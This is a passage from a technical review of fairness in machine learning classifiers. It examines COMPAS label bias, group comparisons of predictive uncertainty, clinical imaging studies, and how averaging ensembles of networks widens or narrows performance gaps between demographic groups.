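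Such features do harm if they mean different things in different groups. If police record a larger share of one group's offences, a person in that group with three recorded offences may have committed fewer than someone in the other group with the same record. A model that isn't given group membership will then overestimate risk for the more heavily policed group. Researchers can check for this by comparing how often people with the same predicted risk reoffend in each group. *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* (2022) analyses measurement errors in one group's features and finds that common fairness constraints are generally not robust to them.

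But that check relies on the labels, and COMPAS counts a new arrest as reoffending. Singh and Castillo object that an arrest isn't a conviction and that arrest rates often differ between demographic groups. Suppose 50 of 100 white defendants reoffend and police arrest 40 of them. The records then count the other ten as non-reoffenders. If a classifier flags 70% of those who truly reoffend and 20% of the rest, its recorded false positive rate is $(0.70\times10+0.20\times50)/60=0.28$, although the true rate is 0.20. If police arrest every Black defendant who reoffends, and the false positive rate for Black defendants is 0.30, the recorded gap is about 0.02 when the true gap is 0.10. *Quantifying and mitigating the impact of label errors on model disparity metrics* (2023) warns that such errors in the test labels make a fairness audit unreliable.

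All these causes may contribute to the error gaps in COMPAS, but neither the error rates alone nor the models' confidence can show how much each contributes.

### Should developers leave these errors alone?

Ali and colleagues would leave the errors in the agreement region as they are. If noise causes these errors, no model can remove them, and a developer can equalise them across groups only by making worse decisions for people whose cases seem clear. The argument is strong when the labels are sound.

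The objection to this method is that it also accepts whatever bias the records contain. If the police arrest one group more readily, accurate models will all learn that bias, as in the earlier example of a manager's ratings, and the method will leave their predictions unchanged. On COMPAS, that would exempt most of the disparity from correction. Wang and colleagues attribute the comparable part of the disparity, which they call aleatoric discrimination, to inherent biases in how the data arise. That is a reason to investigate it, whereas Ali and colleagues treat it as noise.

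In the thesis, Ali argues that the proposal is easier to justify to the people affected because it changes only outcomes that another equally accurate model would also change. Ali concedes that if a developer chooses a simple model because it is easier to interpret, some errors in the agreement region may come from the model's limits rather than from noise. This matters for COMPAS because the main experiments used linear classifiers. Ali doesn't address biased records in this discussion.

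The closest experimental evidence is a test in which Ali and colleagues flipped up to 20% of the labels in the synthetic data. The conventional fair classifier then misclassified many cases, while the disagreement region stayed in the same place. But they flipped the labels at random, regardless of group. All the models would learn a consistent bias against one group, so the disagreement region could stay just as stable.

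Equalising the recorded error rates isn't a safe remedy for biased labels. *Fair Classification with Group-Dependent Label Noise* (2020) shows that it can do harm when label errors are more common in one group. *Recovering from Biased Data* (2019) studies a case in which some of one group's positive cases are wrongly recorded as negative. Under certain conditions, requiring equal true positive rates during training recovers the best classifier, because the cases still marked as positive are a representative sample of the real ones. Requiring equal false positive rates as well fails, because the mislabelled cases distort that rate. Statistical parity doesn't recover the best classifier either, though *Social Bias Meets Data Bias* finds it more robust to biased labels in the sense that a classifier trained on them still satisfies it.

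Ali and colleagues' proposal is reasonable where there is independent evidence that the labels are right, but arrest records don't provide that. Better labels would help more than a different rule for the disagreement region. For the Catalan data, Singh and Castillo counted as reoffenders only people who returned to prison under a new sentence, and excluded those who returned for a crime committed before their earlier term. Researchers at the Catalan justice department checked samples of the labels until the labelling rules matched their own judgments. This approach avoids treating an arrest as proof of a crime, although the labels still depend on whom the police catch and the courts convict.

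## Comparing average uncertainty between groups

The tests described so far sort people by uncertainty and then compare error rates, but Kuzucu and colleagues compare the uncertainty itself. They call a model unfair when its average uncertainty is clearly higher for one group than for another, regardless of its error rates. They also hope the comparison will help explain disparities, since high epistemic uncertainty in one group suggests that the model has too little data about that group, and high aleatoric uncertainty suggests noisy inputs or labels.

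### The measure and its link to errors

For most of their data, Kuzucu and colleagues make ten BNN predictions for each person and split the variance into an aleatoric and an epistemic part. They average each part over a group and take the ratio

$$\mathcal F_u=\frac{\text{average uncertainty of type } u \text{ in group } G_0}{\text{average uncertainty of type } u \text{ in group } G_1}$$

where $G_0$ is usually the minority group and $u$ is aleatoric, epistemic or total uncertainty. A ratio between 0.8 and 1.2 counts as fair, and they apply the same range to ratios of error rates. Their figures add the variances of both class probabilities, so the total is twice the $\bar p(1-\bar p)$ of the earlier section and can reach 0.5.

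They argue that this kind of fairness is independent of the usual kind, so neither implies the other. Proving this takes only one counterexample in each direction, and they offer three artificial datasets. Each has two groups, with 100 cases for every combination of group and label. They keep a fifth of the cases for testing, so each false positive rate below comes from only about 20 cases.

| Dataset ($G_0$ / $G_1$) | Accuracy | False positive rate | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
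|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.4926 / 0.1053 | 0.0001 / 0.0001 |
| Second | 0.95 / 0.95 | 0.05 / 0.06 | 0.1915 / 0.2193 | 0.0011 / 0.0004 |
| Third | 0.74 / 0.93 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.3349 / 0.3229 | 0.0002 / 0.0002 |

In the first dataset, one group's cases are all close to the decision boundary, while the other group's are mostly far from it. In the second, one group's cases spread over a much wider area, so the network has fewer examples near any given case. The two groups have nearly equal error rates in both datasets, but the aleatoric ratio is 4.68 in the first and the epistemic ratio is 2.75 in the second.

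The third dataset matters most for anyone who hopes to detect unfairness from uncertainty. The network's false positive rate is 38% in one group and 4% in the other. Yet both uncertainty ratios are within 5% of equality, so the model would pass an audit of average uncertainty.

These examples prove the formal point, but the first and third depend on a badly calibrated network. Suppose that a model is calibrated within a group and has an error rate of $e$ there. On this scale, its average total uncertainty $U$ must satisfy

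$$e\le U\le 2e(1-e)$$

A case whose less likely label has probability $q$ adds $q$ to the expected number of errors and $2q(1-q)$ to the uncertainty. Because $q$ is at most 0.5, $2q(1-q)$ is never smaller than $q$. The upper limit holds because $2q(1-q)$ is concave, so its average can't exceed its value at the average $q$.

In the first dataset, an error rate of 0.05 allows an uncertainty of at most 0.095, but the network's average for the group near the boundary is 0.49. The network typically gave these cases a probability of about 0.56 while classifying 95% of them correctly. The positive and negative cases in that group don't overlap, so their labels aren't ambiguous, and the high "aleatoric" value reflects their closeness to the boundary.

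In the third dataset, a calibrated model would have an average uncertainty of at least 0.26 for the group with 74% accuracy and at most 0.13 for the group with 93%. The network's two averages are nearly equal because its uncertainty is far too high for the group it classifies well.

Even when a model is calibrated, two groups can have equal uncertainty but different false positive or false negative rates. In the previous section's example of two groups with mirrored risks, everyone with a confident prediction has the same uncertainty and both groups have the same accuracy, but the false negative rates are 0.04 and 0.41. Kuzucu and colleagues are therefore right that comparing average uncertainty can miss a large gap in either rate. It is less likely to miss a large gap in overall accuracy, unless the model is poorly calibrated.

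### COMPAS, Adult and depression videos

Kuzucu and colleagues then applied the measure to real data. The third dataset in the table, D-Vlog, is for detecting depression from the sound and images of 961 YouTube videos. Its inputs were too large for a BNN, so they used an ensemble of five networks.

| Data ($G_0$ / $G_1$) | Accuracy | False positive rate | False negative rate | Aleatoric | Epistemic |
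|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, Black / white | 0.70 / 0.68 | 0.34 / 0.10 | 0.25 / 0.66 | 0.2299 / 0.1578 | 0.0006 / 0.0004 |
| COMPAS, women / men | 0.77 / 0.68 | 0.05 / 0.25 | 0.67 / 0.39 | 0.1599 / 0.2053 | 0.0003 / 0.0006 |
| Adult, Black / white | 0.86 / 0.77 | 0.07 / 0.07 | 0.67 / 0.69 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.0000006 |
| Adult, women / men | 0.87 / 0.73 | 0.06 / 0.08 | 0.68 / 0.69 | 0.01 / 0.01 | 0.0001 / 0.00000006 |
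| Videos, women / men | 0.59 / 0.73 | 0.57 / 0.38 | 0.28 / 0.20 | 0.45 / 0.45 | 0.006 / 0.006 |

On COMPAS, the classifier's average aleatoric uncertainty was 1.46 times as high for Black defendants as for white ones, and its average epistemic uncertainty was 1.55 times as high. The gap in false positive rates also disadvantaged Black defendants. Kuzucu and colleagues read the higher uncertainty as a sign of persistent social inequity, and suggest that comparing uncertainty between groups may reveal biased labels that error rates don't reveal.

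Overconfidence about white defendants could also explain the gap in uncertainty. The classifier was wrong about 30% of Black defendants and 32% of white defendants, so a calibrated model's total uncertainty would be at least 0.30 and 0.32. The actual totals were both lower, at 0.23 and 0.16, and the total for white defendants was only half the minimum. Better calibration might remove or even reverse the gap.

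The epistemic ratio may not reflect missing data either. A network converts a score, the log-odds, into a probability, and this shrinks differences when the probability is near 0 or 1. If the sampled scores for a person have a standard deviation of 0.1, the standard deviation of the probabilities is about 0.025 when they are near 0.5, but only 0.009 when they are near 0.9. The epistemic variance is then nearly eight times as high near 0.5, although the scores vary equally across networks in both cases. A group with more people near the 0.5 threshold will therefore tend to have a higher epistemic average, however many records it has.

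Kuzucu and colleagues nevertheless suggest that more data could help with Black and male defendants, because they see a class imbalance in those groups. But each is the larger group in its comparison, and its labels are more evenly split. In the records, 52% of Black defendants and 48% of men reoffended, compared with 39% of white defendants and 35% of women.

Average uncertainty matches the errors more closely when the groups are defined by age. Defendants under 25 had a false positive rate of 0.41 and an average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.3459, compared with 0.12 and 0.1027 for those over 45. The younger group's average epistemic uncertainty was more than four times the older group's, though the two groups were about the same size. When Kuzucu and colleagues changed the number of units in the network, the amounts of uncertainty changed, but the order of the racial and gender groups by uncertainty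 appeared to stay the same. The order may therefore be more reliable than the ratio between two groups' averages.

The size of a ratio can be misleading, as it is on the Adult dataset. The epistemic ratios are 151 for race and 521 for sex, against a tolerance of 0.2 either side of 1, but both are large because the denominator is close to zero. The epistemic value for women is 0.0001, which means that the sampled predictions for a typical woman differed from their mean by about 0.7 percentage points, compared with about 0.02 points for a typical man. Differences this small would not change many decisions, and the absolute gap between the sexes is one five-thousandth of the scale's maximum.

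The amount of data can't easily explain such ratios. In a simple model, the variance due to limited data is roughly inversely proportional to the number of records. The Adult sample has about nine times as many white people as Black people and twice as many men as women, which would suggest ratios nearer 9 for race and 2 for sex. The figures are also inconsistent. The printed values for sex imply a ratio of at least 750 even after allowing for rounding, and the total uncertainties (0.0003 to 0.0008) are smaller than the aleatoric part they should contain. Men have the lower epistemic uncertainty, but Kuzucu and colleagues describe the gap as bias against men.

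The equal aleatoric uncertainty for men and women on Adult (a ratio of 1.00) is no more reassuring, because the network was almost certain about nearly everyone. Its average aleatoric uncertainty of 0.01 would imply an error rate of at most 1% in a calibrated model, but it misclassified 27% of men and 13% of women. Predicting a low income for everyone would have been correct for 69% of the men and 89% of the women, so the network did only slightly better than that for men and slightly worse for women.

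On the depression videos, the model that combined sound and images classified 59% of women and 73% of men correctly, but every uncertainty ratio was 1.00. The tolerance of 0.2 is loose enough that the ratio of the accuracies, 0.81, also counts as fair.

A model that used only sound did show a difference in uncertainty. Its average aleatoric uncertainty was 0.28 for women and 0.22 for men, a ratio of 1.32. Kuzucu and colleagues attribute this to the dataset's creators cutting every recording at 596 seconds. Videos by women with depression lost 71 seconds on average, while the average video by men was shorter than the limit. This is a plausible example of degraded inputs, but the combined model used the same shortened sound and showed no such difference, even though its accuracy gap was larger. Retraining with clips of equal length would test the explanation directly.

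None of these ratios comes with an interval. Panero and colleagues bootstrap fairness measures by refitting the model on each resampled dataset. The same method would also show how much an uncertainty ratio changes with the sample.

### What a group average can diagnose

A group's average uncertainty can still help to show where data are sparse. The clinical methods paper *Uncertainty of risk estimates from clinical prediction models* argues that fairness checks should include uncertainty by patient group, since a risk estimate alone doesn't show how uncertain it is. A doctor who sees a risk of 10% would want to know if the data were also compatible with 3% or 25%. Estimates are less certain for patients with combinations of characteristics that were rare in the development data.

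Comparing average uncertainty between groups can also reveal missing or noisy inputs. *Principled Uncertainty in Clinical AI* (Anthonio, Olawuyi and colleagues, 2026) tried to show this with 1,000 simulated patients. Average uncertainty was 15.3% higher for patients at rural or primary-care facilities than for those at tertiary hospitals. Of the rural patients, 35.7% were in the quarter of patients with the most uncertain predictions, compared with 13.1% of the tertiary patients. Yet the model's accuracy was 85.5% for rural patients and 82.6% for tertiary patients, a difference well within sampling error.

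The simulation was bound to produce this gap. Anthonio and colleagues simulated missing images for 45% of rural patients and 10% of tertiary ones. Their model combines a patient's records, images and notes by adding up the precision of each source (one over its variance), so removing a source always raises the combined uncertainty. With three equally precise sources, losing one raises the combined standard deviation by 22%. The experiment confirms that the model's uncertainty rises when data are missing, but it can't show that real hospitals have such a gap or that the missing images cause errors.

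Low uncertainty can be just as misleading. The skin-lesion study *Uncertainty Identifies Difficult Samples Across Methods* (2026) found lower entropy for patients with darker skin. It attributes this to the data having almost no malignant cases among them, so a model could predict "benign" with confidence. Other research has found that such models do worse on darker skin. A ratio of average uncertainties would make these patients look like the better-served group, although the study has the least evidence about them.

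Even when a model's probabilities are well calibrated, average uncertainty can't show where in a group a disparity lies. Suppose a model gives everyone in group A a probability of 0.8 for the predicted label. In group B, it gives 64% of people a probability of 0.5 and the rest a probability of 1. On Kuzucu and colleagues' scale, the average uncertainty is 0.32 in both groups, but the error rates are 20% in group A and 32% in group B. All the errors in group B fall on the uncertain 64%. Kuzucu and colleagues acknowledge that an average can miss important features of the distribution.

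To find where the errors lie, a researcher has to compare the groups' error rates at each level of uncertainty, as in the test from the first section. Broad groups can also hide differences between their subgroups. Al Noman and Hashem (2026), in *Beyond Demographic Balance*, predicted deaths in intensive care and found that figures for a single attribute hid different error patterns among subgroups that combined it with other attributes, even some of the larger ones.

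A different remedy is to combine uncertainty with correctness in one measure. Wang, Sivakumar and colleagues (2025), in *Is Your Model Fairly Certain?*, criticise Kuzucu and colleagues for treating the two separately and propose UCerF, a measure for language models. The model has to say whom a pronoun refers to, for example the doctor or the nurse, in two sentences that differ only in "his" or "her". For $k$ possible answers with entropy $H$ in bits, its certainty is

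$$c=\frac{k-2^{H}}{k-1}$$

which is 0 when all the answers are equally likely and 1 when the model is sure of one. Each answer scores $D=c$ if it is right and $D=-c$ if it is wrong, and the fairness of the pair is $1-\tfrac12|D_A-D_B|$.

If a model gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 in both sentences but is right in only one, $c$ is 0.62 in both and the fairness score is 0.38. If it is right both times, with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.6, the score is 0.71. The two sentences have the same average uncertainty in the first case but not in the second, so comparing averages would identify only the second as unfair. In tests of ten open models, Mistral-7B scored poorly on UCerF because of its confident mistakes, which comparing error rates had not revealed.

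UCerF measures equal treatment rather than quality, so a model that is confidently wrong on both sentences gets a perfect score. The paired version also needs two inputs that differ only in group membership. Researchers can create such a pair by swapping a pronoun, but they can't produce the same mammogram from a patient of another race. For data like mammograms, the paper offers a version that compares average scores between groups, but averaging again hides differences within each group.

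### Uncertainty by race and scanner in mammography

Larger tests have used medical images from real patients. Lu, Lemay and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating subgroup disparity using epistemic uncertainty in mammography*, used about 108,000 mammograms from 33 clinical sites. They trained one network design from five random starts to sort the images into four categories of breast density, and drew 100 Monte Carlo dropout predictions for each test image. Breast density affects how radiologists interpret mammograms.

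They measured performance by weighted kappa, the agreement with the radiologists' ratings beyond what chance would produce (1 is perfect). Of their four uncertainty measures, the variance of the predictions comes closest to epistemic uncertainty. Another, one minus the probability of the most likely category, mixes epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty.

| Group | Share of data | Kappa | Variance (thousandths) | One minus top probability |
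|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Race** | | | | |
| White | 80.7% | 0.647 | 3.5 | 0.287 |
| Black | 13.1% | 0.641 | 3.9 | 0.292 |
| Hispanic | 3.7% | 0.573 | 4.3 | 0.285 |
| Asian | 1.8% | 0.627 | 3.5 | 0.296 |
| Other | 0.7% | 0.625 | 3.7 | 0.286 |
| **Scanner** | | | | |
| Senograph | 55.8% | 0.658 | 3.4 | 0.280 |
| Senoscan | 36.4% | 0.641 | 3.7 | 0.304 |
| ADS | 5.4% | 0.599 | 3.2 | 0.272 |
| Other | 2.5% | 0.551 | 5.9 | 0.270 |

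Lu and colleagues found no significant relationship between uncertainty and race. Asian patients had the same variance as white patients, although the data had 45 times as many white patients, so a small share of the data didn't reliably produce high average epistemic uncertainty. Hispanic patients had the lowest kappa and, as one would hope, the highest variance, but their second uncertainty measure was lower than white patients'.

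The scanner results are more worrying. The classifier performed much worse on ADS images than on Senograph images, yet ADS images had the lowest variance of any scanner type. Images from the rarest scanners had the worst performance and by far the highest variance, but the lowest uncertainty as measured by the top probability. A hospital monitoring average variance would have noticed the problem with the rarest scanners but missed the one with ADS, while one using the top probability would have missed both.

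Lu and colleagues also removed the most uncertain cases and tracked the differences in kappa between groups. When they used the variance measure and raised the share of cases removed from 1% to 25%, overall kappa improved from 0.646 to 0.682 and the scanner disparity fell from 0.061 to 0.040. But the racial disparity rose from 0.037 to 0.047, and it also rose with the other three measures.

Part of the rise could be noise. The test set probably had only about 140 Asian patients and 55 of other races, and removing cases makes these groups even smaller. The absolute difference between two noisy estimates is on average above zero even when the groups are equal, and it tends to grow as the samples shrink.

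Race, site and scanner can also be confounded when a study pools data from many sites. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (2026), which studied 133 disease models, avoided this by comparing groups of chest X-ray patients within the same hospital. Racial groups didn't differ significantly in how well the models ranked ill patients above healthy ones, but they did differ in false positive rate at the shared decision threshold. This resembles the mirrored example, because a shift in one group's scores can change its false positive rate without making the model worse at ranking. Despite such a shift, the groups could have the same average uncertainty if one group's scores lay as far above the threshold as the other's lay below it.

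### Does reducing error gaps worsen the uncertainty estimates?

Equalising errors between groups might worsen a model's uncertainty estimates. Mehta, Shui and Arbel tested this in *Evaluating the Fairness of Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimates in Medical Image Analysis*. For each of three tasks, they trained a baseline model, a "balanced" model with equal numbers of training images from both groups, and a model with GroupDRO, a method that reweights each group's loss during training. They took 60 predictions per image from an ensemble with dropout. They count the uncertainty estimates as fair if filtering out uncertain predictions shrinks the performance gap between the groups.

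The first task was to classify skin lesions into eight types, with patients divided at age 60. Balanced accuracy here is the mean accuracy over the eight types.

| Model | Training images | Accuracy, 60 and over / under 60 | Gap | Balanced accuracy, 60 and over / under 60 | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 18,850 | 78.74 / 76.83 | 1.91 | 72.64 / 66.76 | 5.88 |
| Balanced | 8,332 | 77.28 / 76.68 | 0.60 | 63.70 / 66.87 | 3.17 |
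| GroupDRO | 18,850 | 79.55 / 78.38 | 1.17 | 71.95 / 71.33 | 0.62 |

Filtering reduced the baseline's accuracy gap, so the model was usually more uncertain where it made its extra errors on the group with lower accuracy. The balanced model's gap started smaller but grew as filtering removed more cases. GroupDRO's gap shrank for common lesion types but grew slightly for rare types and for overall accuracy. Mehta and colleagues conclude that making a model's performance fairer can worsen its uncertainty estimates.

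The starting gaps in accuracy are too small to compare, though. With 1,985 test images per group, each gap has a 95% interval of about ±2.6 percentage points, so none of the three differs clearly from zero. The gaps for rare types are even noisier. Each age group had only 24 test images of dermatofibroma, a benign skin growth, so the baseline's 29-point gap is a difference of seven images.

On melanoma, balancing cut the accuracy gap between age groups from 10.5 points to 0.7 by raising accuracy for younger patients from 65% to 74%, with no loss for older ones. On squamous cell carcinoma, another skin cancer, the gap shrank from 29 points to 4, but only because accuracy fell from 83% to 17% in the older group and from 54% to 21% in the younger one. The balanced model was trained on 104 images of this cancer, while the baseline was trained on 522.

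That loss of data weakens the main conclusion. Balancing the groups by removing images left the balanced model with less than half of the baseline's training set. (The main text lists 7,251 images per group for this model, but the appendix lists that figure for a separate experiment on sex.) The smaller training set, rather than the attempt at fairness, may have made the balanced model's uncertainty estimates worse. Training another model on 8,332 images drawn at random from the original set would separate the two explanations.

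The second task was to outline brain tumours in scans of 260 patients, and balancing the groups cut the training set from 198 scans to 60. The groups were patients with large and small tumours, so this isn't a test of demographic fairness. For one tumour region, the baseline model's average overlap with the experts' outlines was 82% for large tumours and 56% for small ones. The balanced model did worse on both, at 74% and 49%, and barely reduced the gap. For the tumour as a whole, balancing reduced the gap before filtering from 3.4 points to 1.1, but the gap then grew with filtering.

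In the third task, the model predicted scores on two tests of cognitive decline from the brain scans of 865 people, split into two groups at age 70. On one test, the ADAS-13, the baseline's typical error was 9.7 points for younger patients and 8.2 for older ones. The balanced model, trained on 326 scans instead of 603, was less accurate for both groups and widened the gap from 1.5 points to 1.7. Filtering widened it further. GroupDRO, which used all the data, had lower errors in both groups and reduced the gap to 1.0, and filtering reduced it further.

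In this task, the method that kept all the training data narrowed the error gap and improved the uncertainty estimates. The study gives good reason to recheck uncertainty after any fairness adjustment, but not to expect a general trade-off between a smaller error gap and better uncertainty estimates.

### Uncertainty in other clinical models

Several recent clinical studies compare groups by the size of a prediction set, a list of answers that should include the right one with a chosen probability. *Implementing trust in non-small cell lung cancer diagnosis* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) classifies tissue slides into two cancer subtypes. A set with both subtypes means that the prediction is inconclusive. If every set has one or two members, average sizes of 1.10 and 1.20 would mean that predictions were inconclusive for 10% of one group and 20% of the other.

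Their system, TRUECAM, uses a network designed to recognise unfamiliar inputs and discards parts of each slide that give ambiguous information about the subtype. At a target coverage of 90%, it reduced the racial gap in average set size by 42.2% in one collection of slides and 27.4% in another, compared with sets from an ordinary network. The gap in set size between the sexes fell by 51.6% and 73.0%, and the racial gap in accuracy fell by 38.1% and 78.3%. Discarding the same number of parts at random didn't substantially improve the results, so the choice of parts seems to matter. These results are encouraging, but percentage reductions don't show how large the remaining gaps are.

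Results from another study of tissue slides give a reason not to describe a group as generally "uncertain". *Generating crossmodal gene expression from cancer histopathology improves multimodal AI predictions* (2025) measured set sizes for men and women in two cancer cohorts. Predictions of tumour grade were more uncertain for men in both cohorts. Predictions of survival risk were more uncertain for women in the brain cancer cohort and for men in the kidney cancer cohort.

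A clinician learns more from checking whether the uncertainty is accurate for each group than from comparing its size. *Dual Model Deep Learning for Alzheimer Prognostication* (2025) reports wider prediction intervals for older patients, whose predictions were also less precise. Its predictions of disease progression were worse for patients with little education, but about 94% of their outcomes fell within the intervals. Wider intervals are appropriate for a group that is harder to predict, but a rule requiring equal uncertainty would count them as unfair. Kuzucu and colleagues themselves warn that forcing the estimated uncertainties to be equal wouldn't necessarily change the real ones.

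Ambiguous cases don't always explain a performance gap. The chest X-ray study *From Detection to Mitigation* (2025) used the area under the precision–recall curve to measure how well a model finds ill patients without too many false alarms. The average gap was 1.6 points by sex, 4.1 by age and 8.7 by race. Radiologists had marked some of the diagnoses as uncertain, but no group had a disproportionate share of these marks, so the study concludes that label noise probably isn't a major cause of the gaps. The marks came from radiologists, not the model, so this evidence avoids the calibration problems in the COMPAS and Adult results.

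## What averaging many networks does to disparities

A BNN's decision comes from the average of its sampled predictions, and its uncertainty estimates come from their spread. Averaging usually makes a classifier more accurate, but it can help one group more than another. A BNN could therefore have larger or smaller gaps between groups than a single network, even if nobody used its uncertainty estimates.

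Most of the evidence on how averaging networks affects disparities comes from deep ensembles, whose members are trained separately. *The Disparate Benefits of Deep Ensembles* (Schweighofer, Arnaiz-Rodriguez and colleagues, 2025) compared ensembles of ten networks with their individual members on fifteen tasks.

They trained networks on FairFace, a set of 108,501 photographs of faces, to predict a person's age (under 40 or not), gender or race (white or non-white). For each prediction, the other two attributes served as protected attributes. They also tested these networks on UTKFace, which has more than 20,000 faces. The other three tasks used chest X-rays from the CheXpert dataset. The networks predicted whether an X-ray was free of abnormal findings, and the groups were again defined by age, gender and race. In total, they trained 1,000 networks, using five network designs and five repeats.

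The table gives the change from the average single network to the ensemble for seven of the tasks, using the ResNet-50 design. A plus sign in the last three columns means a larger gap. For the X-rays, performance is the probability that the model ranks a random positive case above a random negative one.

| Test images | Prediction | Groups | Performance | Statistical parity difference | Gap in true positive rate | Average odds difference |
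|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FairFace | Age | Gender | +0.022 | +0.022 | +0.017 | +0.017 |
| FairFace | Age | Race | +0.022 | +0.009 | +0.012 | +0.007 |
| FairFace | Gender | Age | +0.014 | −0.001 | −0.007 | −0.004 |
| UTKFace | Age | Gender | +0.015 | +0.017 | +0.015 | +0.012 |
| UTKFace | Race | Age | +0.021 | +0.013 | +0.007 | 0.000 |
| CheXpert | No finding | Age | +0.005 | +0.001 | +0.008 | +0.003 |
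| CheXpert | No finding | Race | +0.005 | −0.002 | 0.000 | −0.001 |

Averaging many networks improved performance on all fifteen tasks, but it widened some group gaps and narrowed others. The largest reduction was 0.008. All but one of the increases of 0.01 or more came from the networks that predicted age, so there is little evidence of a sizeable effect for other prediction targets.

The increases are also small compared with the existing gaps. When the networks predicted age on FairFace, the statistical parity difference between men and women was 0.173 for single networks and 0.194 for the ensemble. (The ensemble's value is 0.190 in another of the paper's tables.) Adding the second network to the ensemble changed the disparities most, and larger networks tended to show larger changes.

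Accuracy rose for both groups on every task, so a wider gap didn't mean that either group did worse. On the FairFace age task, the ensemble had a higher true positive rate for men and about the same one for women. The false positive rate fell for both, but more for women. Women already had the lower rate, so this widened the gap in false positive rate, which the definition of average odds difference implies grew from about 0.073 to 0.087. The change therefore increased the average odds difference further, although Schweighofer and colleagues describe it as a gain for women too small to offset the gap in true positive rate.

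### Why one group gains more

Averaging can correct a network's mistake only if other networks don't share it. Suppose a lender uses three networks to score two groups, each with ten applicants who would repay. A network gives one of these applicants a repayment probability of 0.8 when it is right and 0.3 when it is wrong. In group A, each network is wrong about two applicants, and no two networks are wrong about the same one. In group B, all three networks are wrong about the same two applicants.

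| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| True positive rate of each network | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| People on whom the networks disagree | 6 | 0 |
| Average probability for a person whom any network misses | 0.63 | 0.30 |
| True positive rate after averaging | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Each network has the same true positive rate for both groups, but their average has a gap of 0.20. The gap arises because averaging raises group A's rate, and no one in group B is worse off. If group A had started with the lower rate, the same disagreement among the networks would have narrowed the gap or reversed it.

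Schweighofer and colleagues measure disagreement by predictive diversity. If $q_m$ is the probability that network $m$ gives to a person's recorded label, the diversity for that person is

$$\text{DIV}=\log\left(\frac1M\sum_m q_m\right)-\frac1M\sum_m\log q_m$$

This is zero if all the networks give the same probability, and positive otherwise. In the example, the group average is 0.056 for A and 0 for B. Diversity is closely related to epistemic uncertainty. *On Joint Regularization and Calibration in Deep Ensembles* (2025) defines diversity without labels, as the mutual information from the entropy split. Averaging can therefore often change a lot for a group with high epistemic estimates.

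The formula also gives the exact amount by which averaging lowers the cross-entropy loss, so by definition the loss falls more for a group with higher average diversity. Higher diversity does not guarantee a larger drop in the error rate, however. If two of the three networks wrongly give an applicant 0.3 and the third gives 0.8, the average is 0.47 and the ensemble refuses the loan, although one of the three networks would have approved it. The diversity for this applicant is 0.115, higher than the 0.093 for each applicant whose prediction averaging corrected.

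*OxEnsemble* (Rystrøm, Fu and Russell, 2025) uses an earlier theorem that shows when disagreement does help. The theorem covers majority votes in "competent" ensembles, roughly those where cases that a minority of the networks get wrong outnumber cases that a majority get wrong. For two classes, the proportion of errors that voting removes is then at most the disagreement rate divided by the average error rate, and at least that ratio minus one. The ratio is zero for group B's repayers in the example, so voting can't help them. The paper applies the theorem to each group's positive cases separately, and shows that an ensemble can widen a gap even if every member keeps it small.

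On the real images, Schweighofer and colleagues found that diversity differed substantially between the groups in tasks where averaging changed the gaps, and very little in tasks where it didn't. Because this is a correlation, they also built a dataset in which they could control the diversity.

### The controlled experiment

The task was to tell T-shirts from shirts in FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. Each input was two pictures, one above the other. In one group, the bottom picture was a copy of the top one. In the other group, it was a different picture of the same type of clothing, so one network might rely on the top picture and another on the bottom one.

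The networks disagreed more on the group with two different pictures, as intended. Averaging raised that group's true positive rate and lowered its false positive rate, but did not significantly change either rate for the other group. Overall accuracy rose from 0.894 to 0.924, and the gap in true positive rate rose from 0.080 to 0.133.

In a second version, one group's second picture was pure random noise. The other group's was a mixture of noise and a real picture in varying proportions.

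| Share of real picture | Accuracy, single / ensemble | Gap in true positive rate, single / ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.844 / 0.849 | 0.015 / 0.010 |
| 0.2 | 0.860 / 0.876 | 0.033 / 0.047 |
| 0.4 | 0.871 / 0.896 | 0.069 / 0.105 |
| 1 | 0.880 / 0.910 | 0.079 / 0.133 |

With no real picture, the groups were identical and averaging did not clearly change the gap. As the share of the real picture rose, the groups differed more in diversity and averaging added more to the gap.

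This is good evidence that averaging can create a disparity in the proposed way, but it doesn't isolate disagreement as the cause. The second picture also contained useful information, which is why single networks became more accurate as it got clearer. So the group with more disagreement also had easier cases. A stricter test would vary disagreement while keeping the single networks equally accurate on both groups.

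### When averaging narrows the gap

Two other studies reached a more hopeful conclusion. Ko, D'souza and colleagues (2023), in *FAIR-Ensemble*, averaged 20 networks and looked at the ten classes on which a single network did worst. With ResNet-50 on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, accuracy rose from 50.7% to 58.3% on those classes, but only from 92.4% to 93.5% on the ten best. The networks also disagreed more on the worst classes, which fits the same explanation.

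Image classes aren't demographic groups, and some of the improvement may be regression to the mean, because one network's results determined which classes counted as worst. But Ko and colleagues also trained networks to recognise blond hair in CelebA, where blond men are rare. Accuracy for blond men more than doubled, from 9.4% to 21.8%, though the ensemble still got nearly four in five of them wrong.

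Claucich, Hooker and colleagues (2025) compared accuracy for men and women directly in *Fairness of Deep Ensembles* and concluded that ensembles reliably narrow gaps in accuracy. In one artificial dataset, where men were a fifth of the training cases and 40% of the women's labels were wrong, averaging 20 networks reduced the gap from 1.9 percentage points to almost nothing. On CelebA, with 80% men in the training data, averaging raised accuracy by 1.5 points for men, for whom the task was harder, and by 0.7 points for women.

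Their chest X-ray results fit this conclusion less well. Women started with lower accuracy and gained more from ensembling, but the gap was smallest with three networks. With more networks, women overtook men and the gap widened in the other direction, because ensembling continued to help women more.

Claucich and colleagues chose training mixtures that partly offset the difference in difficulty between the groups, and they measured accuracy rather than true or false positive rates. Schweighofer and colleagues used different labels and mixtures, and found almost no change in the disparity between men and women on X-rays from the same collection. So the studies don't contradict each other. Averaging favours the group on which the networks make different errors, and that can be either group.

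### Correcting the gap with separate thresholds

Schweighofer and colleagues first tried giving some networks more weight than others, which produced no reliable improvement. They then used Hardt and colleagues' 2016 method, which sets a separate decision threshold for each group. They chose the thresholds on validation data to bring a gap down to 0.05.

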